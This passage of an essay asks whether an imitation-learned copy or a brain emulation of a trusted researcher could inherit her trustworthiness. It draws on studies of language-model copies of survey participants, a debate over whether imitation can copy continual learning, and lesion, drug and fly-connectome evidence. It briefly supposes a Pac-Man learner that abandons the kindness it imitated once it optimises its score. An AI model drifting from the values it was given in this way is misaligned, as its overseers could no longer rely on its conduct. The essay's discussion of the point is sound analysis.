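The misleading clue is often the person's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose Hannah continues the previous day's line of work on 95% of days and drops it on the other 5% because the results have stopped making sense. An imitator that repeats whatever happened the day before will match her on 95% of the recorded days, but working alone, it will never drop a line of work. Its errors all fall on the days when her judgment matters most, and they are easy to miss because its overall score is so high.

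More records of the same kind don't help if the cup is beside the bowl in all of them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same confusion in three robot tasks where a system tried to learn what people wanted from their comparisons of pairs of behaviours, even with a great many comparisons. Developers use similar comparisons to train AI assistants, so an imitator built on such an assistant could have confusions of this kind before it reads anything of Hannah's.

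Deliberately breaking the link does help. The 2019 work trained imitators on different guesses about which inputs mattered, then had them act in situations where the guesses led to different actions. Hannah's laboratory could give the imitator a half-finished project in which the previous week's work was a mistake, and see whether it stops. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where people looked while demonstrating a task to steer the imitator towards what they were attending to. An eye tracker might show that Hannah reads the methods section before the authors' names, but the names could still sway her.

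The builders of an emulation could avoid this confusion by measuring the process behind her choices, but they might bring it back by tuning unknown settings to fit her recorded behaviour.

### How well current copies predict people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested language-model copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered survey questions and played economic games for real money, and did both again two weeks later. To make each copy, the researchers put the participant's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

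An early version of the study had a striking headline figure. As *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports it, the copies matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version repeats the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives these results for questions whose answers the copies had not seen:

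| How the answer was predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Copy with only demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Copy with the interview | 69.4% |
| Copy with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model with the same information, further trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

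The early headline divided by 79.5%, which gives the interview copy a score of 87%. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale, so most of the 87% comes from people answering many of these questions alike. A better scale for Hannah's purposes would put the most common answer at 0 and the person's own consistency at 100. On that scale, the copy with only demographic facts scores 5, the interview copy 50, and the copy with both interview and survey 67.

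A copy can match a person's answers more often than she matches them herself, because people sometimes answer carelessly. If she answers a question "agree" nine times out of ten and "disagree" otherwise, two of her answers to it will match 82% of the time, but a copy that always says "agree" will match her 90% of the time.

Some of the copies' success also comes from looking up answers in the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the explicit answer to about one question in ten, and evidence for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A model that already has a great deal of information about people in general seems to need only a little about a particular person to predict their answers.

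The copies did much worse on the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the copies with both interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. So two hours of interview and a long survey did not help the model predict who would be generous. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Hannah's laboratory cares most about this distinction. Her papers and emails contain many remarks about honest reporting, but only a few occasions when she lost something by being honest.

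Peng and colleagues had earlier found that such copies, which they call "digital twins", are often poor likenesses of the individual. Park and colleagues repeated several of their tests. Copies given only demographic facts agreed with the people they represented 61% of the time, and with the same model given no personal information 75% of the time. Copies given interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. Copies based on a short self-description leaned towards the stereotype of the person's demographic group, while those given interviews and surveys leaned slightly towards the person. But even these copies chose the most profitable option in the games more consistently than people do, a fault that Peng and colleagues had also reported.

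These are all one-step tests. No survey answer changes the next question, so a copy's mistake on one doesn't lead to others. The participants also answered the test questions at about the time of their interviews, so they had little chance to change their minds.

### Whether imitation can copy learning

By her sixth month of research on a new kind of AI system, Hannah would have ideas about it that she lacked in the first, and she might see that her early experiments had measured the wrong thing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that imitation could copy this kind of learning. He and Wyeth, whose case for uploading appeared earlier, argued the point in the comments on another of Wyeth's proposals.

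Byrnes accepted that imitation can capture a snapshot of a person, but he thought it would miss how a person works out new things over weeks and months. He said that language models trained only by imitation are strong in fields people already understand, but that their parameters don't change when they figure something out. They can keep new material in the context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), but he considered this a poor substitute. Wyeth replied that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

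Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and adjusting its network after each game. He proposed stopping its training at grandmaster level, a rating of 2500, and then training a second, general-purpose network on records of all its progress from beginner to that level. Byrnes was sure that the second network, with its parameters then fixed, couldn't continue improving to 3500, far above any human. It could easily copy how AlphaZero plays at any one stage, but to improve as AlphaZero does, it would in practice need something very like AlphaZero's own learning procedure.

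Wyeth agreed that the claim was false, then said he had been thinking of current systems. He expected future imitation learners to do it if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero does. He thought somebody would have to solve continual learning (learning that continues while a system is in use) before language models could match people generally, and that the solution would probably also work for imitation learners.

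This led to a disagreement about safety. Byrnes objected that an imitator with a separate learning method added is no longer a pure imitator, and Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitation covers only pure ones. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program that learns from people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind. Wyeth said he meant a system trained only to imitate, which learns on the job because the person it imitates would.

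They came closest to agreement on a more precise version, in which developers write down a large family of possible learning procedures that includes Hannah's. Training then searches the family for the procedure that best matches how she learned in the past. Byrnes accepted that this would work in principle. But the developers would have to design a family that includes human learning, and the resulting imitator would share part of Hannah's mechanism, much as an emulation does. If the family left out her procedure, training would settle on a different one that fit her records, and the copy might learn quite differently from then on.

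### The linear algebra test

Byrnes returned to the question in 2026, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. In the comments, he proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't cover.

His reason is that a transformer processes each new word through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication. A human student spends weeks on this, and her brain changes as she learns, so a page that meant nothing in the first week makes sense in the fifth. The model's parameters stay the same, so Byrnes thinks it has to make sense of the whole chain of ideas from scratch every time it writes a word.

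One commenter replied that the model can write notes to itself, so if its later layers work out something about matrices, its early layers can then read it. Byrnes answered that the model would have to understand the notes from scratch, just as it would a textbook. The commenter thought that further training might teach a model to write notes it could take in quickly, and added that a lot of useful AI research may not require such deep new ideas. Another commenter blamed the transformer and said that a network with a large, continually updated memory might do better. Byrnes granted that such a network could exist, but doubted that training would ever find it.

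Some experiments on this train networks on records of another program's learning. Byrnes thinks they mostly fail to separate learning how to learn from learning how to do the task. A network trained on records of the other program becoming good at a game may do well later simply because it copies the good play. To tell the two apart, he suggests cutting off the records before the other program reaches its best and checking whether the imitator goes on to do better than anything it was shown. One commenter offered a published graph as an example of such improvement, but withdrew it after Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably been shown better play than the graph included.

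Another commenter reported running a small experiment that comes closer. A network with a running memory learned to imitate a simple method for choosing among gambling machines with unknown payouts. It had trained on runs of 50 choices, yet it kept learning up to the hundredth. The result is informal, and the method is very simple, since it only has to track how often it has tried each machine and what it won. The experiment suggests that imitation can copy a way of learning when there is so little to track, but Hannah's way of learning about a new field probably involves far more.

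Developers can also keep changing a model's parameters after its first training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. Hannah's imitator could use this method to keep up with her as long as she did the learning first and supplied new demonstrations. If the imitator continued learning without her, it would be changing by a method that engineers had chosen, and trusting Hannah is not a reason to trust that method.

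Byrnes's strongest claims go beyond the evidence, since nobody has run the linear algebra test. But the laboratory doesn't need to settle whether imitation could ever copy human learning, because it would be relying on a particular imitator to learn as Hannah would over several months. No experiment so far has shown an imitator doing that for anyone.

An emulation would learn as Hannah does only if its builders also got its update rules right, the rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience. With the wrong rules, an emulation that started as an excellent copy could become a poor one within months. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Hannah and her emulation both start out 90% confident in each verdict of an automatic test that is right only half the time. Each time they check a verdict, Hannah moves her confidence 10% of the way towards 100% if the verdict was right,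 or towards 0% if it was wrong, while the emulation moves only 2% of the way. The laboratory would find no difference between them if it compared them before the first check, but after twenty checks Hannah's confidence would have fallen to about 55% on average, and the emulation's to only about 77%.

To catch an error like this, the laboratory would have to watch both Hannah and the copy learn. This is possible with an imitator, whose makers could train it on Hannah's records up to January, give it everything she reads from February to April, and compare what the two have concluded by May. An emulation would have no living Hannah to learn alongside, so the laboratory could only compare how it learned new things with how she had learned different things before.

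## The level of neural detail that fixes values and judgment

To emulate Hannah, the laboratory would have to choose how small the parts of the model should be. A model made of whole brain regions would take little computing power to run, but Hannah's regions connect to one another in much the same way as everyone else's. A model of every atom would leave nothing out, but nobody could scan a brain that finely or run the result. The useful level, if there is one, lies somewhere in between and still includes everything her values and judgment depend on.

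### From brain regions to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain, adapted from a list John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop that led to their roadmap. From the fourth level down, each level keeps the contents of the one above and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and how it is processed, with no neurons |
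| 2. Brain regions | Regions as working units, wired as is typical for the species |
| 3. Populations of neurons | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
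| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins and their places in the cell |
| 10–11. Single molecules | Positions of molecules and, at the last level, quantum effects |

The fly model that Eon joined to a virtual body is at level 4. Levels 1 and 2 require a small amount of very complicated information about what each brain region does, so the builders would have to understand Hannah's judgment before they could copy it. Emulation was supposed to make that unnecessary. The more detailed levels require an enormous amount of simple information, such as the types and positions of molecules.

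Modellers can stop at a given level of the brain only if events at that level don't depend on the details beneath it, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, because an engineer can work out what a program will do from its ones and zeros without following the currents in the chip. In turbulent water, by contrast, nobody can predict the large movements without simulating the small ones.

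The condition is easy to write in the notation used earlier for emulation, where f is the rule that takes the brain's full state x and its input I to the next state. Let π(x) be the part of the state that the model keeps, such as each neuron's firing and the strengths of its connections. Scale separation at that level means that some rule F satisfies, to a good approximation,

π(f(I, x)) = F(I, π(x))

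for every state the brain might be in. Suppose Hannah's brain could be in two states with the same firing and the same connections but different amounts of the chemical serotonin. If the two states lead to different firing later on, no rule F can be right about both, and the builders have to add serotonin to what the model keeps.

Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation as an assumption, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if it did not hold at any workable level. They think the synapse is one likely place for it, where a simple model of the synapse's effect on signals might replace its detailed chemistry. They also mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour.

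The right level of detail may also depend on how long the copy has to work. Adult brains grow some new neurons, but this takes more than a week to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that builders could probably ignore it in an emulation meant to run for only a few days, but Hannah's would have to run for months.

An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from level 8 or 9. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and thought a full account of how neurons compute would probably require level 6 or below. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5. These were informed guesses by people interested in emulation, who had no emulation to test them on.

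Randal Koene, who also took part, later told Muehlhauser in an interview that he expected a mixture of levels. Most of the model might need only the timing and patterns of neural firing, while certain places might need finer detail, for example to distinguish types of receptor. He called this "strictly a hunch", and answered "yes-ish" on scale separation. He complained that the roadmap concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what a component does from its input and output signals.

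Koene's complaint shows a limit to the contrast between emulation and imitation. Every emulation has a lowest level, below which the builders reproduce only what each part does. If that level is the synapse, the emulation imitates each synapse, and its rule for a synapse could fail under distribution shift for the same reason that an imitator of the whole person could. For example, a rule fitted to synapses in calm, rested tissue might be wrong for the same synapses after weeks of anxiety, so the builders have to model a range of chemical conditions too.

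### Enough detail for which purpose

No level is sufficient in general, because an emulation can succeed at different things. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish these criteria, among others:

- An *individual brain emulation* has activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, and keeps most of the person's memories and skills.
- A *social role-fit emulation* can take over a job that normally needs a human. At the limit, people who know the original couldn't tell which of the two was answering.
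- A *mind emulation* has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original's.
- A *personal identity emulation* is a continuation of the original person.

They concentrate on the first and set the other three aside as hard to define or measure. Muehlhauser framed his questions to Koene around the social role to avoid arguments about consciousness and identity. That was sensible for an interview about engineering, but the social-role criterion isn't enough for inherited trust. It concerns what the copy does in front of people, so a good imitator could meet it too, and the laboratory wants the copy for work that nobody will check.

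Inherited trust doesn't need the mind criterion either. Whether the copy is conscious matters a great deal to how the laboratory should treat it, but an unconscious copy that weighed evidence as Hannah does would still produce research worth relying on. The copy also doesn't need to *be* Hannah. Philosophers could deny that it was her and still expect it to report an awkward result. Conversely, someone can remain the same person but lose the qualities that made colleagues trust her.

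The individual criterion comes closest, but it is too weak as worded. If a stroke made Hannah careless, her brain would still be more like her old brain than like anybody else's, and she would keep most of her memories and skills. A copy with the same fault could meet the criterion. For an emulation to inherit the trust placed in Hannah, it must resemble her in whatever produces her values and judgment. It must also learn as she would, so that the resemblance lasts as long as the work does.

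### Forward dynamics and update rules

The distinction between responding and learning divides the builders' task in two. Forward dynamics are the rules by which neurons respond to input from moment to moment, given their present state. They work alongside the update rules, which govern learning. In a simplified version, the two are

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t); w(t), c(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + U(s(t), u(t), w(t), c(t))

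Here s is the fast-changing state of the neurons, such as their voltages, and u is sensory input. The slower quantities w include connection strengths, and c stands for chemical conditions such as dopamine levels. F gives the forward dynamics and U the update rules. A wiring map supplies only part of w, at one moment.

The rules operate on very different timescales. Neurons respond within milliseconds, and synapses weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds after use. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and connections grow and disappear over days to weeks. According to the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, most existing models set U to zero, and a model frozen in this way would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

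The memo argues that people differ mainly in their wiring. It allows about 100 bits per synapse, or roughly 2 petabytes for a whole brain. Each neuron's own settings take about 1,000 bits, which adds less than 1% to the total. Update rules would be largely the same in everybody, so researchers might work them out once, then adjust them to Hannah using her genes and proteins. The memo also argues that these rules are sensitive to chemistry. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and sleep loss disrupts learning. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent and recognisable, but would drift from the original much as a person might after long use of a drug.

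Both claims could be true, but counting bits shows how much there is to record, and a setting that takes few bits to record can still have a large effect. Suppose that colleagues thank Hannah for 60% of the awkward results she reports and resent the other 40%. Let V be how rewarding she has come to find reporting, with each thanks counting as +1 and each resentful reply as −1. After each reply r, V changes by a(r − V), where a is a small learning rate. If a is the same for both kinds of reply, V settles on average at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. Now suppose that her emulation learns twice as fast from resentment. Its average settles where gains and losses balance:

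0.6(1 − V) = 2 × 0.4(1 + V), so V = −0.2/1.4 ≈ −0.14

Hannah and her emulation start with the same wiring and knowledge and differ by one number in the update rule, yet she would come to find reporting slightly rewarding and the emulation would come to find it slightly unpleasant. All the figures are invented, and Hannah may be honest no matter how people react.

The memo is less convincing about forward dynamics, which it considers fairly robust because patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. Thinking and speaking are signs of intelligence, but the laboratory also needs to know whether these patients still care about the same things as before and act on them.

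### What memories are made of

The closest thing to a large survey of neuroscientists on how much neural detail matters for values is a survey about memory. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 who had published on the physical traces of memory and 279 from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, rather than molecular details inside cells.

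Agreement was much weaker on what a scan would have to capture. Most respondents thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require capturing structures about 500 nanometres across, and most thought it would not require the atomic make-up of molecules. They reached no clear consensus on the scales in between, which include synapses, receptors and most of Sandberg and Bostrom's lower levels. Asked whether a perfect static snapshot, molecules included, would be enough in principle to read out even one specific memory, 46% agreed and 32% disagreed.

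Survey respondents also imagined having an animal's brain preserved with its structure intact, and general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave. Their median estimate of the chance that somebody could in theory use these to build an emulation with the animal's own long-term memories was 40%. The median rose to 62% when they imagined also having electrical recordings from the same animal's brain cells.

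Respondents were divided on whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% describes neither cluster well. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied to the invitation, and some respondents described their own answers as wild speculation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran the survey to test a published claim that there was a clear consensus on where memories are stored. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, an earlier review by Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), similarly found that most studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive proof was still missing.

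Even complete agreement about memory wouldn't settle the question of values. Hannah remembers what happened when she withdrew a faulty result, and perhaps also a rule that researchers should do so. A copy could recall both without feeling inclined to act on either.

### A man who knew what to do

Something similar happened to a patient known as EVR. Before his illness, he was in charge of the accounts at a house-building firm, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. Surgeons then removed a large tumour from behind his forehead, which left damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

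*Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that EVR had above-average intelligence and memory after the operation and did very well on many psychological tests. But he went through two divorces in two years, drifted from job to job and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. He could spend two hours or more choosing a restaurant, comparing seating plans and menus. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested his social knowledge in 1991 and found that he could still retrieve it and reason with it. He could work out how to handle a social problem in the clinic, even though he made bad choices in his own life.

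*Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* contrasts EVR with people who never learn acceptable behaviour. He had learned it and behaved that way for most of his life, then stopped. It isn't obvious whether he had lost his values or his judgment. He damaged his own interests as well as other people's, which looks more like a failure to weigh options than a turn to selfishness. Either way, a copy of Hannah with the same fault might describe how a careful researcher should treat an awkward result and then not do it, so comparing its answers with hers on a hundred questions could miss the fault.

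EVR is one man, and nobody had given him the same tests before his tumour, but other patients with vmPFC damage support the general picture. *The neurobiology of moral sense* describes indifference to broken moral rules and little empathy for victims, particularly after damage on the right side. It also describes severe antisocial behaviour in people whose damage came early in life, before they had finished learning how to treat others. One woman with early damage never expressed guilt, could not keep a job and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. EVR could at least say what the rules were. If the same circuits help people both to acquire values and to act on them, an emulation with a fault there might go wrong straight away or only as it learned.

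Hannah's values probably have no single location, though. Surgeons and neurologists have seen similar changes in character after damage to the outer prefrontal cortex, the front of the temporal lobes and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps to control hormones, hunger and thirst. So the laboratory couldn't expect to preserve her character if it modelled the vmPFC in fine detail but the rest of the brain only roughly.

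*The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional response doesn't explain how patients with vmPFC damage behaved in two experiments. They were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save several others, which suggests that their emotions had become weaker. The same patients also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. They turned down unfair offers more often than the comparison groups, as though their anger had become stronger. The review also points out that the game involved real money, whereas in the trolley case the patients only had to say what somebody ought to do.

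Lesions show which circuits matter but not how finely an emulation has to model them, because a lesion removes a large piece of tissue at every level of detail at once. Drugs are more informative about the detail required, because they change the brain's chemistry while leaving most of its wiring in place.

### Drugs that change what people do

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Reports accumulated of patients on these drugs who began to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked into this in 3,090 patients, whom they selected at random from people attending clinics in the United States and Canada. They published the study in 2010. MDedge gives these figures from an earlier conference presentation:

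| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of having a disorder, which were 17 to 83 among patients on an agonist and 7 to 93 among the rest. If the drugs caused the whole difference, they would account for about one extra case for every ten patients treated.

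The study couldn't prove that dopamine agonists cause impulse control disorders, because it recorded who had a disorder at only one time and doctors chose who took which drug instead of assigning the drugs at random. Younger patients, for instance, are more prone to these disorders, and doctors may also prescribe agonists to them more often. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* also reports that a manufacturer supported the study.

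Later studies strengthen the case for a causal effect. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found impulse control disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's, and the risk rose with the dose of agonist. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, people taking agonists reported most types of compulsive behaviour more often than those who had stopped. We would expect both patterns if the drugs were responsible, though neither study assigned the treatment at random.

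Estimates of how common the problem is vary widely. In *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai*, Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016) found it in 9 of 217 patients, or about 4%, and confirmed each diagnosis through an interview with a specialist. About 45% of patients in the European survey reported at least one compulsive behaviour, but that survey also counted milder behaviours and other kinds, such as excessive devotion to a hobby. Differences in treatment and in patients' willingness to admit to such behaviour may also explain some of the variation.

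These disorders can occur without a change in values. A man who gambles away his savings may care about his family as much as ever and be horrified at himself. Hannah's laboratory would still have a problem, because her good conduct depends on her being able to act on her concerns. The figures also do not show whether the patients' intelligence was unaffected, so EVR remains the clearer example of intelligence surviving a change in conduct.

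*Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) provides more direct evidence about moral judgment, from healthy people. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin, and compared it with a placebo and another drug. On citalopram, people were more likely to judge that harming one person to save several was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Citalopram therefore had the opposite effect from vmPFC damage on both tests.

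The same research group followed this up in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), starting from its earlier finding that most people dislike causing pain to others more than they dislike suffering it. According to the review *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, boosting serotonin increased people's aversion to harm, while levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, made them less altruistic. This supports the 2010 result, but a replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

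Researchers disagree about what serotonin changes. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* proposes that it increases the value people place on what happens to others. It also discusses evidence that serotonin makes people hold back from anything they expect to be unpleasant, since even a modest reduction removes that hesitation. On the second account, a volunteer on citalopram might care no more about the victim than before, but find the act harder to approve. An emulation's builders would want to know which account is right, because the two could lead to different behaviour in a new situation.

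Suppose that reporting an awkward result would ruin a paper on which Tom's job depends. A copy of Hannah with a stronger aversion to harming people might keep quiet to protect him, which would make it kinder but less reliable. This is only an illustration. *Normal Human Variation* warns against drawing broad conclusions from the citalopram study, because its dilemmas were hypothetical, involved innocent victims and often had no agreed right answer. It argues that they don't show that citalopram would stop a passenger from tackling a hijacker.

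The drug studies make it unlikely that wiring and firing thresholds alone fix a person's conduct. The same brain, with nearly the same connections, tends to make different choices when its chemistry changes. This suggests that a model needs at least the state of chemical modulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder includes from level 5, and perhaps the concentrations added at level 6. They think modelling all such interactions is probably crucial. In 2008, researchers already knew of more than 200 substances that modulate neurons and expected to find about 50 more.

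But the builders may not need to track every molecule. Dopamine from a single release spreads beyond the synapse and can affect receptors up to about 20 micrometres away. A model could track its concentration in each small block of tissue and adjust the neurons there accordingly. Scale separation might then still hold for values, provided the model included these few extra quantities and the right rules for their effects.

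### How much change a character survives

People also remain themselves through much biological disturbance. Sandberg and Bostrom mention patients who wake from comas and people who recover after nearly drowning in cold water, whose brain activity had stopped for a time. Long-term memories also survive when surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation completely. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe how the tiny spines that carry many of the synapses on mature hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold, then grow back in the same places when the tissue warms.

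Hannah's character must therefore be stored in something more stable than the current pattern of activity. Koene argues that brains have features that make them predictable, such as redundant groups of neurons that fire in the same patterns. Their components can also vary considerably without changing what a circuit does, as the crab's stomach rhythms showed. The drug effects were also limited. Of the patients on dopamine agonists, 83% had none of the four disorders. In the Spanish study, those affected were more likely to have had an impulsive personality or a disorder of this kind before their illness. Citalopram likewise had a stronger effect on volunteers who were already high in empathy. The drugs seem to have acted on existing dispositions, which is some reason to think that a modest chemical error would push Hannah's emulation toward tendencies she already had.

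But a brain's recovery from a disturbance is weak evidence that builders can leave a mechanism out of an emulation. A chilled brain still has the proteins and genes that restore it when it warms up, and after a drug wears off, the patient's own chemistry takes over again. An emulation has only the restoring processes that its builders included. If they set its response to dopamine too high, the error would persist, like the effect of a drug that the patient never stops taking.

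The comparison may also be too pessimistic because a drug disturbs a brain whose other parts have adjusted to normal chemistry, whereas builders could tune the rest of a model to make up for what they left out. For example, they could fix serotonin's effects at Hannah's usual level. Her emulation might then behave like Hannah on an average day. But it would not become more cautious after a frightening mistake if that change in Hannah depended partly on serotonin.

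On present evidence, the workshop's range of levels 4 to 6 still looks reasonable, but the coarsest level, a spiking network, is riskier for values than for knowledge. A spiking network with accurate connections might retain much of what Hannah has learned, but whether she acts on it seems to depend also on chemical systems that reach most of the brain and on update rules that the wiring doesn't contain. Koene's mixture of levels fits this evidence better than a single level for everything, as long as somebody can identify where the finer detail matters.

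Zanichelli and colleagues regard the amount of biological detail a faithful emulation needs as one of the field's central open questions. They propose answering it in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal and test which details a model needs. Their report leaves out whether an emulation would preserve personality. Their programme could show whether a model without certain molecules still learns to avoid a bad smell, but it would test much less directly whether a model of Hannah would still report a result that embarrassed her friends.

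## What a partly faithful emulation would be worth

The first emulation of Hannah would almost certainly omit or approximate some of the processes that affect her behaviour. Even builders who chose the right level of detail would lack some measurements and have to guess others. Such a partial copy might still hold a conversation and do useful work, but how far her laboratory could trust it would depend on what its faults had damaged. For now, the only working models that offer any guidance are of much smaller animals.

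### How accurate the fly models are

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested the brain model that Eon later put into a virtual body. They used it to predict which types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis to feed, then switched on 106 types in living flies, one type at a time, to check the predictions.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
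|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The predictions were right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with one false alarm. The wiring clearly contributed, since stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated a feeding motor neuron in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

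Shiu and colleagues could explain some of the misses. One neuron type, Phantom, probably works by quieting a neuron that holds feeding back. In the model, no neuron fires until something excites it, so Phantom had no activity to quiet. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model leaves out. When the team disrupted a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced.

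A second model from the same year fills in more of the unknowns. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and trained the remaining settings until the network could detect motion. The trained network then predicted how neurons throughout the fly's motion pathway respond. This probably works because a fly's visual system is very good at detecting motion, so making the model good at it pushes the unknown settings towards the fly's. It is hard to think of a task that would do the same for Hannah. Training her emulation to write excellent reviews, for example, might make it an excellent reviewer without giving it her priorities.

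Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a newer map that includes the nerve cord and keeping Shiu's settings. They chose 15 pathways whose role in the living fly was already clear from experiments, wrote down the criteria for success beforehand, and required each effect to disappear when they rewired the network at random. Seven pathways met every condition, including those for tasting sugar and for grooming with the front legs. Four failed. The other four worked only partly, or only after the team supplied something missing from the model. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump partly through an electrical synapse, which lets current pass directly from cell to cell. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses there, and the signal didn't get through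 until the team added the electrical synapse by hand.

Passing the test did not guarantee the right behavior. Two of the seven successes were steering pathways, which sent a stronger signal to the legs on the side the team had specified in advance, but in the simulated body that signal turned the fly the wrong way.

A complete wiring diagram may reveal little about how a nervous system works. Researchers have had one for the roundworm for forty years, yet signals spread through the living worm differently from what the anatomy predicts, as Minnick and colleagues note. The most ambitious worm model combines a nervous system, a body and an environment, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the animal.

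### What each fault would damage first

In an emulation of Hannah, a complete lack of lasting learning would be the easiest fault to spot. If its synapses never changed, it could follow a conversation only while its current neural activity retained what had been said. If someone asked it after lunch about a paper it had read that morning, it would not remember the paper.

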